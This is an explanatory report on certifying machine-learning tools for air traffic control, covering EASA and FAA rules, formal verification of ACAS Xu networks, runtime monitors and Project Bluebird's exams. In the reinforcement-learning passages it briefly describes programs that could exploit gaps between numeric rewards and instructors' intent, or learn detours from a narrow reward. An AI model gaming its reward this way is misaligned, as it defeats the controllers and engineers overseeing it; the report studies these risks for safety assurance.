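Both kinds assume that future flights will resemble the recorded ones. Suppose heavy long-haul aircraft at one airport nearly always leave in the evening. The network might use the time of day as a substitute for weight, a shortcut similar to the hospital cues in the X-ray study. It would score well in every test, because the test flights follow the same timetable, but its predictions would get worse if an airline moved those departures to the morning. Even perfectly accurate data would not reveal the shortcut, but an engineer who asked why the network needed the time of day might find it.

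EASA commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways to meet these objectives. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's announcement of the final report, the researchers studied data representativeness, generalisation and robustness. They tested methods on complex aviation uses and proposed a working version of the W-shaped process. EASA used the first findings in Issue 02 and is using the final report to write its rules.

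#### Robustness and the deployed model

A robust network does not change its answer much when its input changes slightly. The provider might require that, for every flight in the domain, a change of up to 100 feet in reported altitude never moves the predicted altitude by more than 300 feet. Testers can check this for many flights, but not all. They also need to check noisy, missing and unusual inputs.

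Finally, the provider has to verify the version of the model that will run in the control centre. Developers usually train networks on powerful computers and then convert them for other hardware, sometimes by storing each parameter with fewer digits. This rounding may change the answer for a few flights even if it barely affects average accuracy. The provider can run the same 10,000 test flights through both versions and investigate every large difference. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers can make this comparison only after integrating the model into the wider system. The surrounding code still has to meet conventional software standards.

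Assurance continues after launch. The provider records inputs and outputs, compares predictions with what the aircraft did, and looks for conditions the original data did not cover.

### Explanations for engineers, investigators and controllers

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need a detailed view of the system's inner workings, while controllers need explanations they can use while directing traffic.

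Suppose the network predicts that an aircraft will climb at 2,500 feet a minute, but the aircraft climbs at only 1,200 and comes too close to another. Investigators have weeks to replay the recorded inputs, change them one at a time to see which ones affected the prediction, and check whether the training data contained similar flights. They may learn where else the network is likely to fail, which engineers need to know before they correct it.

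The controller had perhaps a few seconds to look at the prediction. A list of influential inputs would not have helped, but a shaded band showing that the climb rate was uncertain might have, or a warning that the network had little data on that type of aircraft. EASA wants explanations during operation because they help users anticipate what the system will do, understand its actions and trust it. Users can also trust a system too much, so an explanation that makes every prediction look convincing could do harm.

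"Reliable" is the hardest part of EASA's definition to satisfy. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heatmaps and rules extracted from a network as possible techniques, but these are post-hoc explanations and may not match what the network computed. An investigator can test a suspected cause by running the network again, but a controller has to trust the explanation.

EASA recognises that developers may be unable to explain a network fully. Its guidance refers to opening the black box "as much as practicable" and includes separate measures for the risk that remains. In the example, the provider could keep a conventional short-term conflict alarm that does not use the network's predictions. Opacity therefore does not in itself rule the network out, but the provider is expected to compensate for it.

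### How the demands rise with risk

How much EASA asks for depends on the AI level and the assurance level. A Level 1A predictor and a Level 2B system that acts on its own predictions might contain the same network, but the Level 2B system needs much more evidence about how it shares work with the controller. A predictor whose errors could contribute to a collision needs stronger evidence than one that only helps to plan staffing.

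Issue 02 also limits the assurance levels at which machine learning can be used. EASA will at first accept no networks trained by supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, at the three strictest ED-109A levels (AL1 to AL3) or the two strictest ED-153 levels. It will accept unsupervised learning, in which software finds patterns in unlabelled data, only at AL5 or the lowest ED-153 level. Its reasons include limited experience and the lack of agreed ways to meet some of the hardest objectives.

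Engineers can sometimes justify a lower assurance level for a component by pairing it with an independent one. EASA does not allow this inside the learned part of a system, so a provider could not meet the limit by splitting a critical task between two networks. The provider could still design the wider system so that a failure does less harm, for example by using conventional software for the critical step.

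A different rule applies to AI tools that organisations use in their own work. In its 2026 paper, EASA suggests that a tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. An engineer could use an opaque model to propose test cases for the conflict tool and check each case against the requirements. If the engineer relied on the model to decide that testing was complete, the model would need its own evidence.

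EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs training, a workable way to override the system and a role they can realistically perform when things go wrong. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) lists the loss of skills among the risks that developers should assess. A controller who has let software handle routine climbs for two years may be slow to take over when it fails.

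### What binds today in Europe

Article 108 of the EU's AI Act amends the EU's main aviation safety law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139. Under the amendment, authorities writing aviation rules for AI that serves as a safety component must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements cover risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act does not impose them directly on air traffic service providers, and "take into account" leaves the authorities room to adapt them.

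EASA's response is a rulemaking task called RMT.0742. EASA published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2. A second proposal will fit these specifications into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. AVweb reported in September 2026 that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

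The second proposal matters more for air traffic control. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* terms of reference list Regulation 2017/373 on air traffic services and the rules on controllers' licences among the regulations the agency intends to amend. Until EASA amends them, a provider with a machine-learning tool must justify it under rules that were not written for machine learning.

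On 3 June 2026, EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The proposed issue adds Level 3 systems, symbolic AI and reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). Symbolic AI works from explicit rules and facts, so it may be easier to inspect. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error from rewards, usually in a simulator.

Reinforcement learning changes what developers have to show about their data. Developers of a climb predictor can compare its training set with real flights. If software learned to issue headings in a simulator, its developers have to show that the simulated traffic, weather and pilots were realistic and varied enough, and that the reward matched what controllers want. A program rewarded only for avoiding conflicts might learn to send every aircraft on a long detour.

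| Document | Status in late 2026 | Effect on an air traffic service provider |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation (EU) 2017/373 | Binding | It must assess the safety of any change, including a learned tool |
| AI Act, Article 108 | Law | None directly; it binds those who write aviation rules |
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Published guidance | Voluntary, but a guide to what EASA expects |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; comments closed | None yet |
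| Second proposal, for individual domains | Planned | None yet |
| Concept Paper Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed | None yet |

Guidance can become legally binding for a particular project. EASA writes in its AI roadmap that it already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product with new features that existing rules do not cover.

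### The American approach

The FAA is starting from individual projects. In July 2024, it published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which sets out principles and planned work but no detailed requirements. The roadmap covers aircraft and related systems in flight and excludes the use of AI to make airspace more efficient, so it offers little guidance on a system such as SMART.

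The FAA wants developers to use existing safety rules except where these prove inadequate. It acknowledges that the traceability rules are inadequate for machine learning. It proposes to address this by gaining experience with low-risk uses, agreeing on evidence for each one, and later turning the results into general guidance.

The roadmap distinguishes between learned AI and learning AI. Learned AI is fixed after training, so engineers can assess it before it enters service, and they must assess each later version too. Learning AI keeps changing as it operates, so nobody can assess every version in advance, and any assurance would have to cover the way it learns. For example, if a climb predictor updated itself every night, a week of faulty temperature readings could make its predictions less accurate without anyone approving the change.

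The FAA estimated that shared methods for highly critical learned AI might be possible in three to five years, or 2027 to 2029. It expected learning AI, which keeps changing while in use, to remain a research topic for more than three years. EASA's Issue 02 likewise covers only models that developers freeze before approval.

The first neural network to go through this process is a small one, built by Collins Aerospace, that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that by 2025 the company and the FAA had agreed on how to show that the network complies with the airworthiness rules. A wrong recommendation would do little harm because the pilot decides whether to follow it, which suggests why the FAA likes to begin with simple cases.

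The network also replaced a conventional algorithm that needed much more computing power. Engineers could run the old algorithm on any flight and compare the results, so they had something close to a specification. The climb predictor has no such reference, because the only way to find out how fast an aircraft will climb is to watch it. Collins's success is encouraging for networks that imitate known calculations, but it is weaker evidence about networks that learn something nobody could specify.

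The FAA also plans for an industry standard for validating black-box algorithms in cases where external testing is adequate, but the roadmap gives no date for it. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that ended in September 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

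The FAA's principle that people should treat AI as a computer, not a colleague, conflicts with EASA's language. The FAA argues that AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot, because pilots who expect human behaviour will misjudge how the system fails, and because responsibility should stay with the system's designers. EASA describes people and AI at Level 2B as a team that collaborates and shares "situation awareness", though it adds that software does not have such awareness and that it uses the phrase for ease of reading. The FAA's worry is still reasonable, since a controller who thinks of the software as a teammate may assume that it has noticed a storm when nobody gave it weather data.

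Britain has published less detail. The CAA has issued five principles for AI and automation. A notice from the country's military regulator, MAA (2025), is more specific. It recommends that early uses of machine learning in aircraft rely on supervised learning with large, high-quality datasets, and on models that stay fixed after training within a defined operational design domain. This is close to EASA's position, and the notice cites EASA's concept paper.

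### The joint industry standard

A shared standard could spare developers from satisfying each regulator separately. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one. The standard, which will be named ED-324 and ARP6983, is meant to do for machine learning what existing standards do for conventional software. It covers aircraft and air traffic systems.

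SAE International and EUROCAE's joint standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, is still a draft. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presentation to the FAA reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a target date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for companion reports on its use and on reinforcement learning.

The first edition will cover only supervised learning in models that do not change in service. It leaves out information security and human factors, so a provider that followed it would still have to show that controllers can use the tool safely. The 2025 draft extends to AL3 and to the second-strictest ED-153 level. EASA's Issue 02 excludes both, so a provider could have a standard for a function that EASA would not yet consider. The two documents set the same limit for aircraft equipment.

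EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late for its own rules, and insists that the standard continue to cover air traffic systems. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on the development process and gives too little weight to the finished model. It wants developers to set requirements for measurable properties of the model and its data, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. These properties include the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and how completely the data cover the domain.

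The FAA has a point, because two teams can follow the same process and produce networks of very different quality. But tests of the finished network can also miss problems. In the climb example, a test on last year's flights would miss the shortcut based on the time of day, while a review of how developers chose the inputs might find it. The developer of an opaque model needs both kinds of evidence because they cover different failures.

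### Objections

Manufacturers mainly fear having to do the same work twice, once for the FAA and once for EASA. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the two regulators cannot agree on a common process, the extra cost could stop companies from using machine learning at all, even where it would improve safety. They want the regulators to accept each other's findings and run joint pilot projects. The employers of Bezzecchi and colleagues would benefit from lower costs, but the FAA and EASA have also promised to reduce duplicated work.

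Companies also have trouble planning because regulators' timelines are missing or uncertain. Weitering (2024) notes in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that EASA gives expected dates for each phase of AI adoption, with human-AI teaming this decade and fully autonomous airliners around 2050, while the FAA gives no dates. Accounts of EASA's timeline also differ. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 before 2035.

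A more basic problem is that current technology may not be able to meet all of the objectives. EASA acknowledges this in Issue 02 and restricts AI to less critical functions until the technology can meet them. This protects the public, but experience will accumulate slowly and only with systems whose failures matter less. For example, a climb predictor might work well for ten years and still provide little evidence about software that issues headings.

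The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks EASA is going too far. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and warned against rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. This position would exclude Level 2B and above. The association also considers black-box systems unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It adds that such software may produce a made-up answer without alerting the user when it reaches the edge of its operational design domain.

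EASA replied in the same article that its proposal deliberately limits how critical an AI system can be, forbids learning during operation and requires monitoring in service. It also said that explanations and human-centred design would help operators to understand a system's limits and intervene. These measures address the fear that software will become uncontrollable or operate outside its domain. They do not meet the pilots' demand that people be able to understand the processing itself. Few large neural networks could satisfy that demand, so it would exclude some that EASA would allow into service with other protections.

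## Could a learned system be shown safe enough to keep aircraft apart?

A learned system might be shown safe enough if conventional software limits what the learned part can do. Engineers can sometimes prove that an opaque component never gives certain dangerous outputs, or add a simpler program that blocks them. Researchers have taken this approach furthest in collision avoidance, where software picks one of a few instructions for a single aircraft. Controlling a whole sector, the block of airspace that one controller or a small team looks after, is much harder. In Britain's Project Bluebird, two experimental programs took a version of the trainee controllers' exam in 2025, and both failed on safety.

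### Collision avoidance as a table

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that tells the crew to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. It is a last defence if controllers have failed to keep aircraft apart. ACAS X is its planned successor, and a version called ACAS Xu gives turning instructions to unmanned aircraft.

The designers of ACAS X did not write a rule for each kind of encounter. They built a mathematical model of how two aircraft move, with probabilities for what might happen next, and set a high cost for a near-collision and lower costs for unnecessary alerts. A computer then calculated the expected cost of every instruction in every situation:

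*C*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × min *C*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the instruction and *c* is the immediate cost. The sum covers every situation *s*′ that could follow, weighted by its probability *P*, and assumes that the system will choose the lowest-cost instruction *a*′ from then on. In ACAS Xu, seven quantities describe the situation, including the distance between the aircraft, their speeds and headings, and the previous instruction. The system can order a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or report "clear of conflict", meaning that no turn is needed. In flight, it looks up the situation in a table of these costs and gives the instruction with the lowest cost.

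The table is calculated, not learned from training examples, but it is too big for most aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full calculation produces hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers shrank the ACAS Xu table by a factor of about 180, but it still took up more than 2 gigabytes, and a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table, and these fit into less than 3 megabytes.

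This is an unusually favourable case for a learned component, because the table gives the right answer for every situation in it.

### What a proof covers

Formally verifying a network means proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range, including untested ones. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave the best-known early demonstration, on the ACAS Xu networks.

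Each network has 300 units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If engineers knew which units were outputting zero, they could treat the rest of the network as linear equations. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one at a time. The Reluplex program searches for an input that would break the property, and if the search finishes without finding one, the property holds. The program fixes a unit's state only when it has to, and fixing about 10 percent of the units was often enough to determine the rest.

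One of the properties says that if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching fast, the network will not report "clear of conflict". In symbols, whenever

1,500 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ *θ* ≤ 0.06, *ψ* ≥ 3.10, *v*₁ ≥ 980 and *v*₂ ≥ 960,

then *C*(clear of conflict) > min *C*(*a*).

The distance *ρ* is in feet, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the two aircraft in feet per second. The angle *θ* is the direction of the other aircraft and *ψ* is its heading, both measured in radians relative to the heading of the aircraft using the system. The last line means that some other instruction always has a lower cost. Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks it applies to, in just under eight hours.

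Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. One check timed out, and another timed out on 4 of 45 networks. Two properties were false for at least one network. The researchers judged one of these failures acceptable and planned to correct the other, a real disagreement with the table, by retraining.

The proof about oncoming aircraft provides only limited reassurance. At those speeds, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn would move an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The network's advice is right at that point, but whether the aircraft collide depends on what it advised during the previous minute.

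Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whole encounters instead of single answers. They worked backwards:

1. They took every possible near-collision, meaning two aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and divided these into about 1.3 million groups.
2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
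3. They ran the networks on those earlier positions to see whether they would have given the instruction that led to the near-collision.
4. They repeated this until no earlier position fitted, or until the aircraft were more than 10 nautical miles apart, where the system is not yet active.

The researchers rounded positions, speeds and headings to make the number of cases finite, then replayed the near-collisions with the original networks. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience and another aircraft that flew in a straight line. Even so, they usually found a real failure in under a minute. In one failure, the aircraft was already moving clear of the other's path when the network turned it back.

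Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. When Bak and Tran simulated aircraft that were also closing vertically, they found about one near-collision in 21 million encounters. Developers had evaluated the original system on 1.5 million simulated encounters, mainly to see whether it reduced the total number of near-collisions. A system can reduce that total and still cause some near-collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

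Bak and Tran could prove a rounded version of the system safe only when the aircraft flew at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They found another failure at 964 feet per second. With both speeds fixed at low values, however, a complete proof took about a minute. Narrowing the conditions of use can therefore make a proof possible, but a proof for high speeds alone doesn't cover an aircraft once it slows down.

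A proof about a trained network also may not hold for the version installed on the aircraft, because of the rounding differences described earlier. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) suggest reserving part of the permitted error for these differences and checking that the installed version stays within that allowance. Reluplex itself used arithmetic that rounds, so its proofs are not completely certain.

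### Safety nets

Engineers can also accept that the network makes mistakes and correct them in advance. The safety net from Christensen and colleagues at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, combines a network with a small table of corrections. The researchers run the network on every situation in the original table and store the correct answer wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, a conventional program checks the small table first and uses the network only if the current situation is not in it.

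They tested this on two simplified, open-source systems inspired by ACAS X.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Situations stored in the error table | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Total size | 4.8 megabytes | 223 megabytes |

Both combinations fit in the memory of current aircraft computers, and both match the original table in every situation checked. A safety net avoids the difficulty of limiting a network's error on new data, described in the previous section, because it treats the table as a complete list of inputs. A less accurate network needs a longer list of corrections but is just as safe.

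The guarantee applies only to the listed situations. The horizontal system uses 41 values for each angle, about one every nine degrees if they are evenly spaced, and rounds real measurements to the nearest one. The proof of agreement for an earlier French design covered continuous ranges, but only for one pair of speeds and for aircraft at the same height. The DLR version also fixes the speed of both aircraft, at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full ACAS Xu would have around 1.2 billion situations, compared with 53,792 in theirs, so the safety net would be much larger. It would also reproduce any mistakes in the original table.

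This kind of safety net therefore needs a complete list of correct answers that is short enough to check. Nobody has such a list for a sector with 15 aircraft, because the number of possible situations is practically unlimited.

A runtime monitor, a program that checks outputs during operation, only has to detect an unacceptable instruction, not find the best one. For each instruction a learned controller proposed, a conventional monitor could calculate the range of paths each aircraft might follow, from the slowest plausible climb to the fastest. It would block the instruction if any two aircraft could lose separation.

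Blocking an instruction helps only if the aircraft are safe without it. The monitor could therefore accept an instruction only if all the aircraft would then stay apart without further instructions. This rule would reduce capacity, because the monitor would block some climbs that would have ended safely.

### Project Bluebird

Trainee controllers in Britain learn the same rule, which their instructors call ensuring separation. Suppose one aircraft needs to climb through the level of another whose path it will cross. A trainee might approve the whole climb because the aircraft looks likely to get through in time. An instructor would want the climbing aircraft to stop 1,000 feet below the other until their paths have crossed, in case it climbs slowly.

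This rule largely decided the results of Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapted the five-month basic course that NATS gives new controllers. Two programs each controlled simulated traffic in three half-hour exercises that the team had held back for testing. Instructors wrote a report on each run, and a certified assessor gave the final grades.

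Neither program is a neural network. Hawk follows rules its developers wrote after interviewing controllers, and Falcon searches for efficient flight paths by repeatedly adjusting them.

| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
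| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The assessor's comments on both programs record no loss of separation, so both would have scored perfectly on a simple count of violations. But in one set of exercises, Hawk failed to ensure separation six times. It also issued one unsafe instruction and only afterwards gave the headings that made it safe. If those comments cover all three exercises, Hawk made a safety error about once every 13 minutes.

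The improvement between January and August shows an advantage of readable software. Assessors complained that Hawk had missed agreed exit levels and planned only for the short term, and the developers changed its logic to fix both problems. According to an account published by CANSO, the trade body for air navigation providers, one of the programs that failed in January did so because of a lack of processing power, not because of its design.

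Carvell and colleagues held the programs to the trainees' standard but did not publish a direct comparison of the two. They did show that instructors could grade both in the same way. At least seven instructors scored each of 19 recorded runs, and their agreement was moderate (0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1) and no worse for programs than for people. The exam also left out radio communication and human factors, and trainees who pass it still need more training before they control real traffic.

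### Learning by trial and error

Project Bluebird has developed five programs, including some that use reinforcement learning. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulator in which these programs practise. It reproduces the 32 sectors of the London control centre and draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. A program can issue the usual instructions, such as a new heading, level or speed, and receives rewards for good results.

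Reinforcement learning needs thousands of hours of practice. The simulator runs a single sector at about 50 times normal speed, so simulating 10,000 hours of traffic would take just over eight days.

The choice of reward is a bigger problem. Hawk and Falcon avoided violations and still failed, so a program rewarded only for avoiding violations could learn to rely on last-minute corrections. Bluebird's researchers are trying to turn the instructors' comments into numerical rewards, but a program might exploit a gap between those rewards and what the instructors meant. If the program were a neural network, nobody could find the fault by reading its rules.

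Many researchers have applied reinforcement learning to conflicts between aircraft, recently in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) and *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025). Carvell and colleagues argue that academic work in this field usually simplifies the task to suit the technology, so a high success rate may be weak evidence of how well a system would control real traffic. The 2025 exams did not include Bluebird's own reinforcement learning programs, so the most opaque candidates have no grade on this standard.

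Changing the task can also make a program easier to check. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Mallard, a Bluebird program for airspace with fixed, satellite-guided routes. Mallard chooses from a limited set of options instead of every possible path, so conventional software could check each option before it chooses.

### Rare events and imperfect simulators

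A dataset of 20 million flights would contain about 20 examples of an event that occurs once in a million flights, and quite possibly none of an event a hundred times rarer. The records also show only what followed the instructions human controllers gave. Pepper and colleagues leave for future work both radio failures and aircraft that stray into controlled airspace.

Developers can simulate rare events, but only those they think of. Bak and Tran's method is better where it is practical, because it starts from the accident and finds the events that lead to it. It worked for two aircraft and five instructions, but would be far harder to apply to a whole sector. A monitor offers more general protection because it does not depend on the training data. For example, if an aircraft stops answering the radio, a fixed rule could keep all other traffic away from every path it might take.

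The simulator can also be wrong about ordinary flights. Pepper and colleagues tested its predictions on a week of real traffic from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common type in that airspace, the average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, 44 percent better than the standard industry model. But if an error of that size lasted two minutes, the predicted height would be off by more than 1,100 feet, which is more than the required vertical separation.

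The simulator's designers deal with this by generating many plausible descents for each aircraft, so that a program cannot rely on a single prediction. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) sets out an argument, modelled on a safety case, that the simulator is accurate enough. Pepper and colleagues present only part of the evidence, mainly for descending 737-800s and for the simulator's copies of the training exercises. Part of the simulator is itself a learned model, and they say it is unclear whether engineers should assess the simulator and the controlling program separately or together.

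Live data provide a stronger test. Karp and Iannotta reported in the magazine Aerospace America that the Bluebird partners planned a trial for 2026 in which a program would receive live traffic data and send its instructions only to simulated aircraft. The data would flow one way, so the program could not affect real flights. Researchers would compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty.

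This would reveal many errors in the simulator, but the real aircraft follow the human controller, not the program. If the program turns a simulated aircraft left and the controller turns the real one right, the simulated traffic no longer matches the real traffic, and the recording cannot show whether the left turn would have worked. Shadow tests of a sepsis alarm do not have this limitation.

### Pilots who do something else

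Pilots sometimes respond late, mishear an instruction or refuse it because of a storm ahead. Bak and Tran assumed that none of this would happen, so the failures they found could occur even with perfect pilots. Bluebird's simulator includes delayed responses and can also simulate misunderstandings.

Conventional software can handle much of this problem. Radar data arrive about every six seconds and sometimes include the level the crew has selected on the autopilot. If the program clears an aircraft to 20,000 feet and the crew selects 22,000, a monitor can detect the mismatch before the aircraft climbs too far. A turn in the wrong direction takes longer to notice. The program would therefore need to leave enough room for someone to correct a pilot's mistake, which again means ensuring separation.

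### A controller who has to take over

The hardest obstacle is the reliance on a person to step in when the software fails. A controller who directs traffic keeps track of where each aircraft is going and why, but one who has watched a reliable program for two hours may have lost track of much of this. That controller then has to take over in a situation the software could not handle.

Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, argue that safety depends on how an AI component interacts with people, procedures and other systems, not on the component alone. Stroeve and Everdij work at NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. Their framework uses a seven-step cycle to rate a design as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable in ten areas, including safety, human factors, security and legal liability. Developers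 then revise the design and repeat the cycle as it matures.

Stroeve and colleagues applied the framework to the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, a research system that helps controllers decide the order of aircraft. A bad sequence could increase a controller's workload, but the controller would remain in charge, so the case provides little evidence about what happens when a controller must suddenly take over. They note that no AI with a medium level of automation is yet in use in aviation operations, so their conclusions are qualitative.

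The best way to ease the takeover problem is to make takeovers less sudden. If every instruction keeps the aircraft separated for the next ten minutes without further action, a controller has ten minutes to understand the traffic when the program stops. The display could also show which aircraft will need attention first. This would work well if the computer simply failed, but less well if the program had been making an unnoticed mistake or if a line of storms made it impossible to guarantee ten minutes of safe flight.

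Providers could also limit traffic to what a controller can handle alone. That would be sensible in a trial, but would remove much of the reason for automating the task.

### What would justify a first trial

A first trial could cover one quiet, high-altitude sector, with a program that suggests instructions and a controller who decides whether to send them. Letting the program send them itself would be a separate step. Before the first step, a regulator could reasonably ask for the following:

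- The program passes every part of the trainee exam, including safety, on exercises that its developers have never seen.
- It runs on live data for long enough to include winter storms, summer thunderstorms and equipment failures, and controllers review every serious disagreement.
- Engineers build the monitor to conventional assurance standards and test it with deliberately unsafe instructions.
- Controllers practise taking over after long quiet periods, and researchers measure how long they need to find every developing conflict.

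The provider would also need to turn its safety target into a limit for the learned part. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to do this for a system that warns taxiing pilots about no-entry signs. Pai starts from a limit of one failure in 1,000 flight hours, works out how much of that the image recognition may contribute, and then derives how often the network may miss a sign in a single picture.

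A similar calculation for a sector, with invented figures, might allow one unsafe instruction in ten million to reach a pilot. If the monitor misses at most one unsafe instruction in 10,000, the program can propose up to one unsafe instruction per 1,000. By the rule used earlier for failure-free tests, the monitor would support its figure by blocking 30,000 unsafe instructions without a miss, and the program would support its own by proposing 3,000 varied instructions, none of them unsafe. Both tests are feasible. The weak point is the assumption that the program and the monitor fail independently, since a wrong wind forecast could mislead both at once. The monitor should therefore use separate data where possible and allow for large errors.

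Hawk, the better of the two programs by its final grades, would not yet qualify. If it made a safety error every 13 minutes, a controller would have to reject several suggestions an hour or rely on the monitor to block them. Meanwhile, the technology behind the simulator has a safer use: NATS (2026) reports that it assessed human trainees in autumn 2025 on a platform built with that technology.

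## Do explanations help people catch an AI system's errors?

Explanations can make clinicians somewhat more accurate when an AI system gives good advice, but experiments have found little evidence that they help clinicians notice bad advice. In a trial with 457 American clinicians, deliberately biased AI made diagnoses less accurate, and heat-map explanations did not significantly reduce that harm. There is much less evidence on air traffic controllers. Researchers disagree about whether regulators should require explanations.

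### The dispute over opacity

Rudin wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions because post-hoc explanations are unreliable and because, she argues, using interpretable models instead of black boxes usually sacrifices little accuracy. Her evidence for the second claim includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models were simple.

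Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS, the court tool, needs about 130 inputs, while the three-rule model needs only two. If staff mistype 1 percent of inputs, nearly three quarters of COMPAS forms will contain an error, compared with about 2 percent of forms for the three-rule model.

Rudin says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. Her case is weakest for images, although she thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

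The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite view in 2019, pointing out that doctors already rely on treatments nobody can fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. London concludes that regulators should ask whether a system has proved accurate at a specific task, and restrict it to that task. If they insisted on a readable but less accurate model, some patients would go undiagnosed.

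This argument depends on evidence that most devices lack. London wants developers to test systems on data from varied settings and then in prospective trials against standard care. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because a network may fail on one brand of scanner, while a drug like aspirin is the same chemical in every hospital.

The pneumonia models treated asthma as a sign of low risk. London replies that such a model correctly predicts who will die under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs that care. He is right, but the developers recognised the problem only because they could read one of their models.

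His reasoning applies less well to air traffic control. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts understand causes well enough to predict how a bridge will carry a load. Keeping aircraft apart is closer to engineering, because the geometry of two flight paths is well understood. The worst failures in air traffic control are also too rare for a trial to measure how often they happen.

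In a 2021 *Science* article, Babic, Gerke and colleagues accept opaque models in much of medicine but oppose requiring makers to explain them. They argue that a post-hoc explanation may not match what the model computed, so a doctor who reads it gains only "ersatz understanding". Changing a few pixels in an image may produce a very different explanation. Requiring explanations would also discourage developers from using the models that are hardest to approximate, which may be the most accurate for images and genetic data.

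They make an exception for decisions about fairness. If software decided which patients got a limited number of dialysis machines, they would prefer an interpretable model, even if it were somewhat less accurate, so that people could know the rules in advance.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), also oppose requiring explanations. They describe how current methods can mislead doctors about individual patients, and recommend rigorous validation on the developers' own data and on outside data. But validation does not solve the doctor's problem either, because a doctor who knows that a network is right for, say, 90 percent of patients still doesn't know whether it is right about a particular patient.

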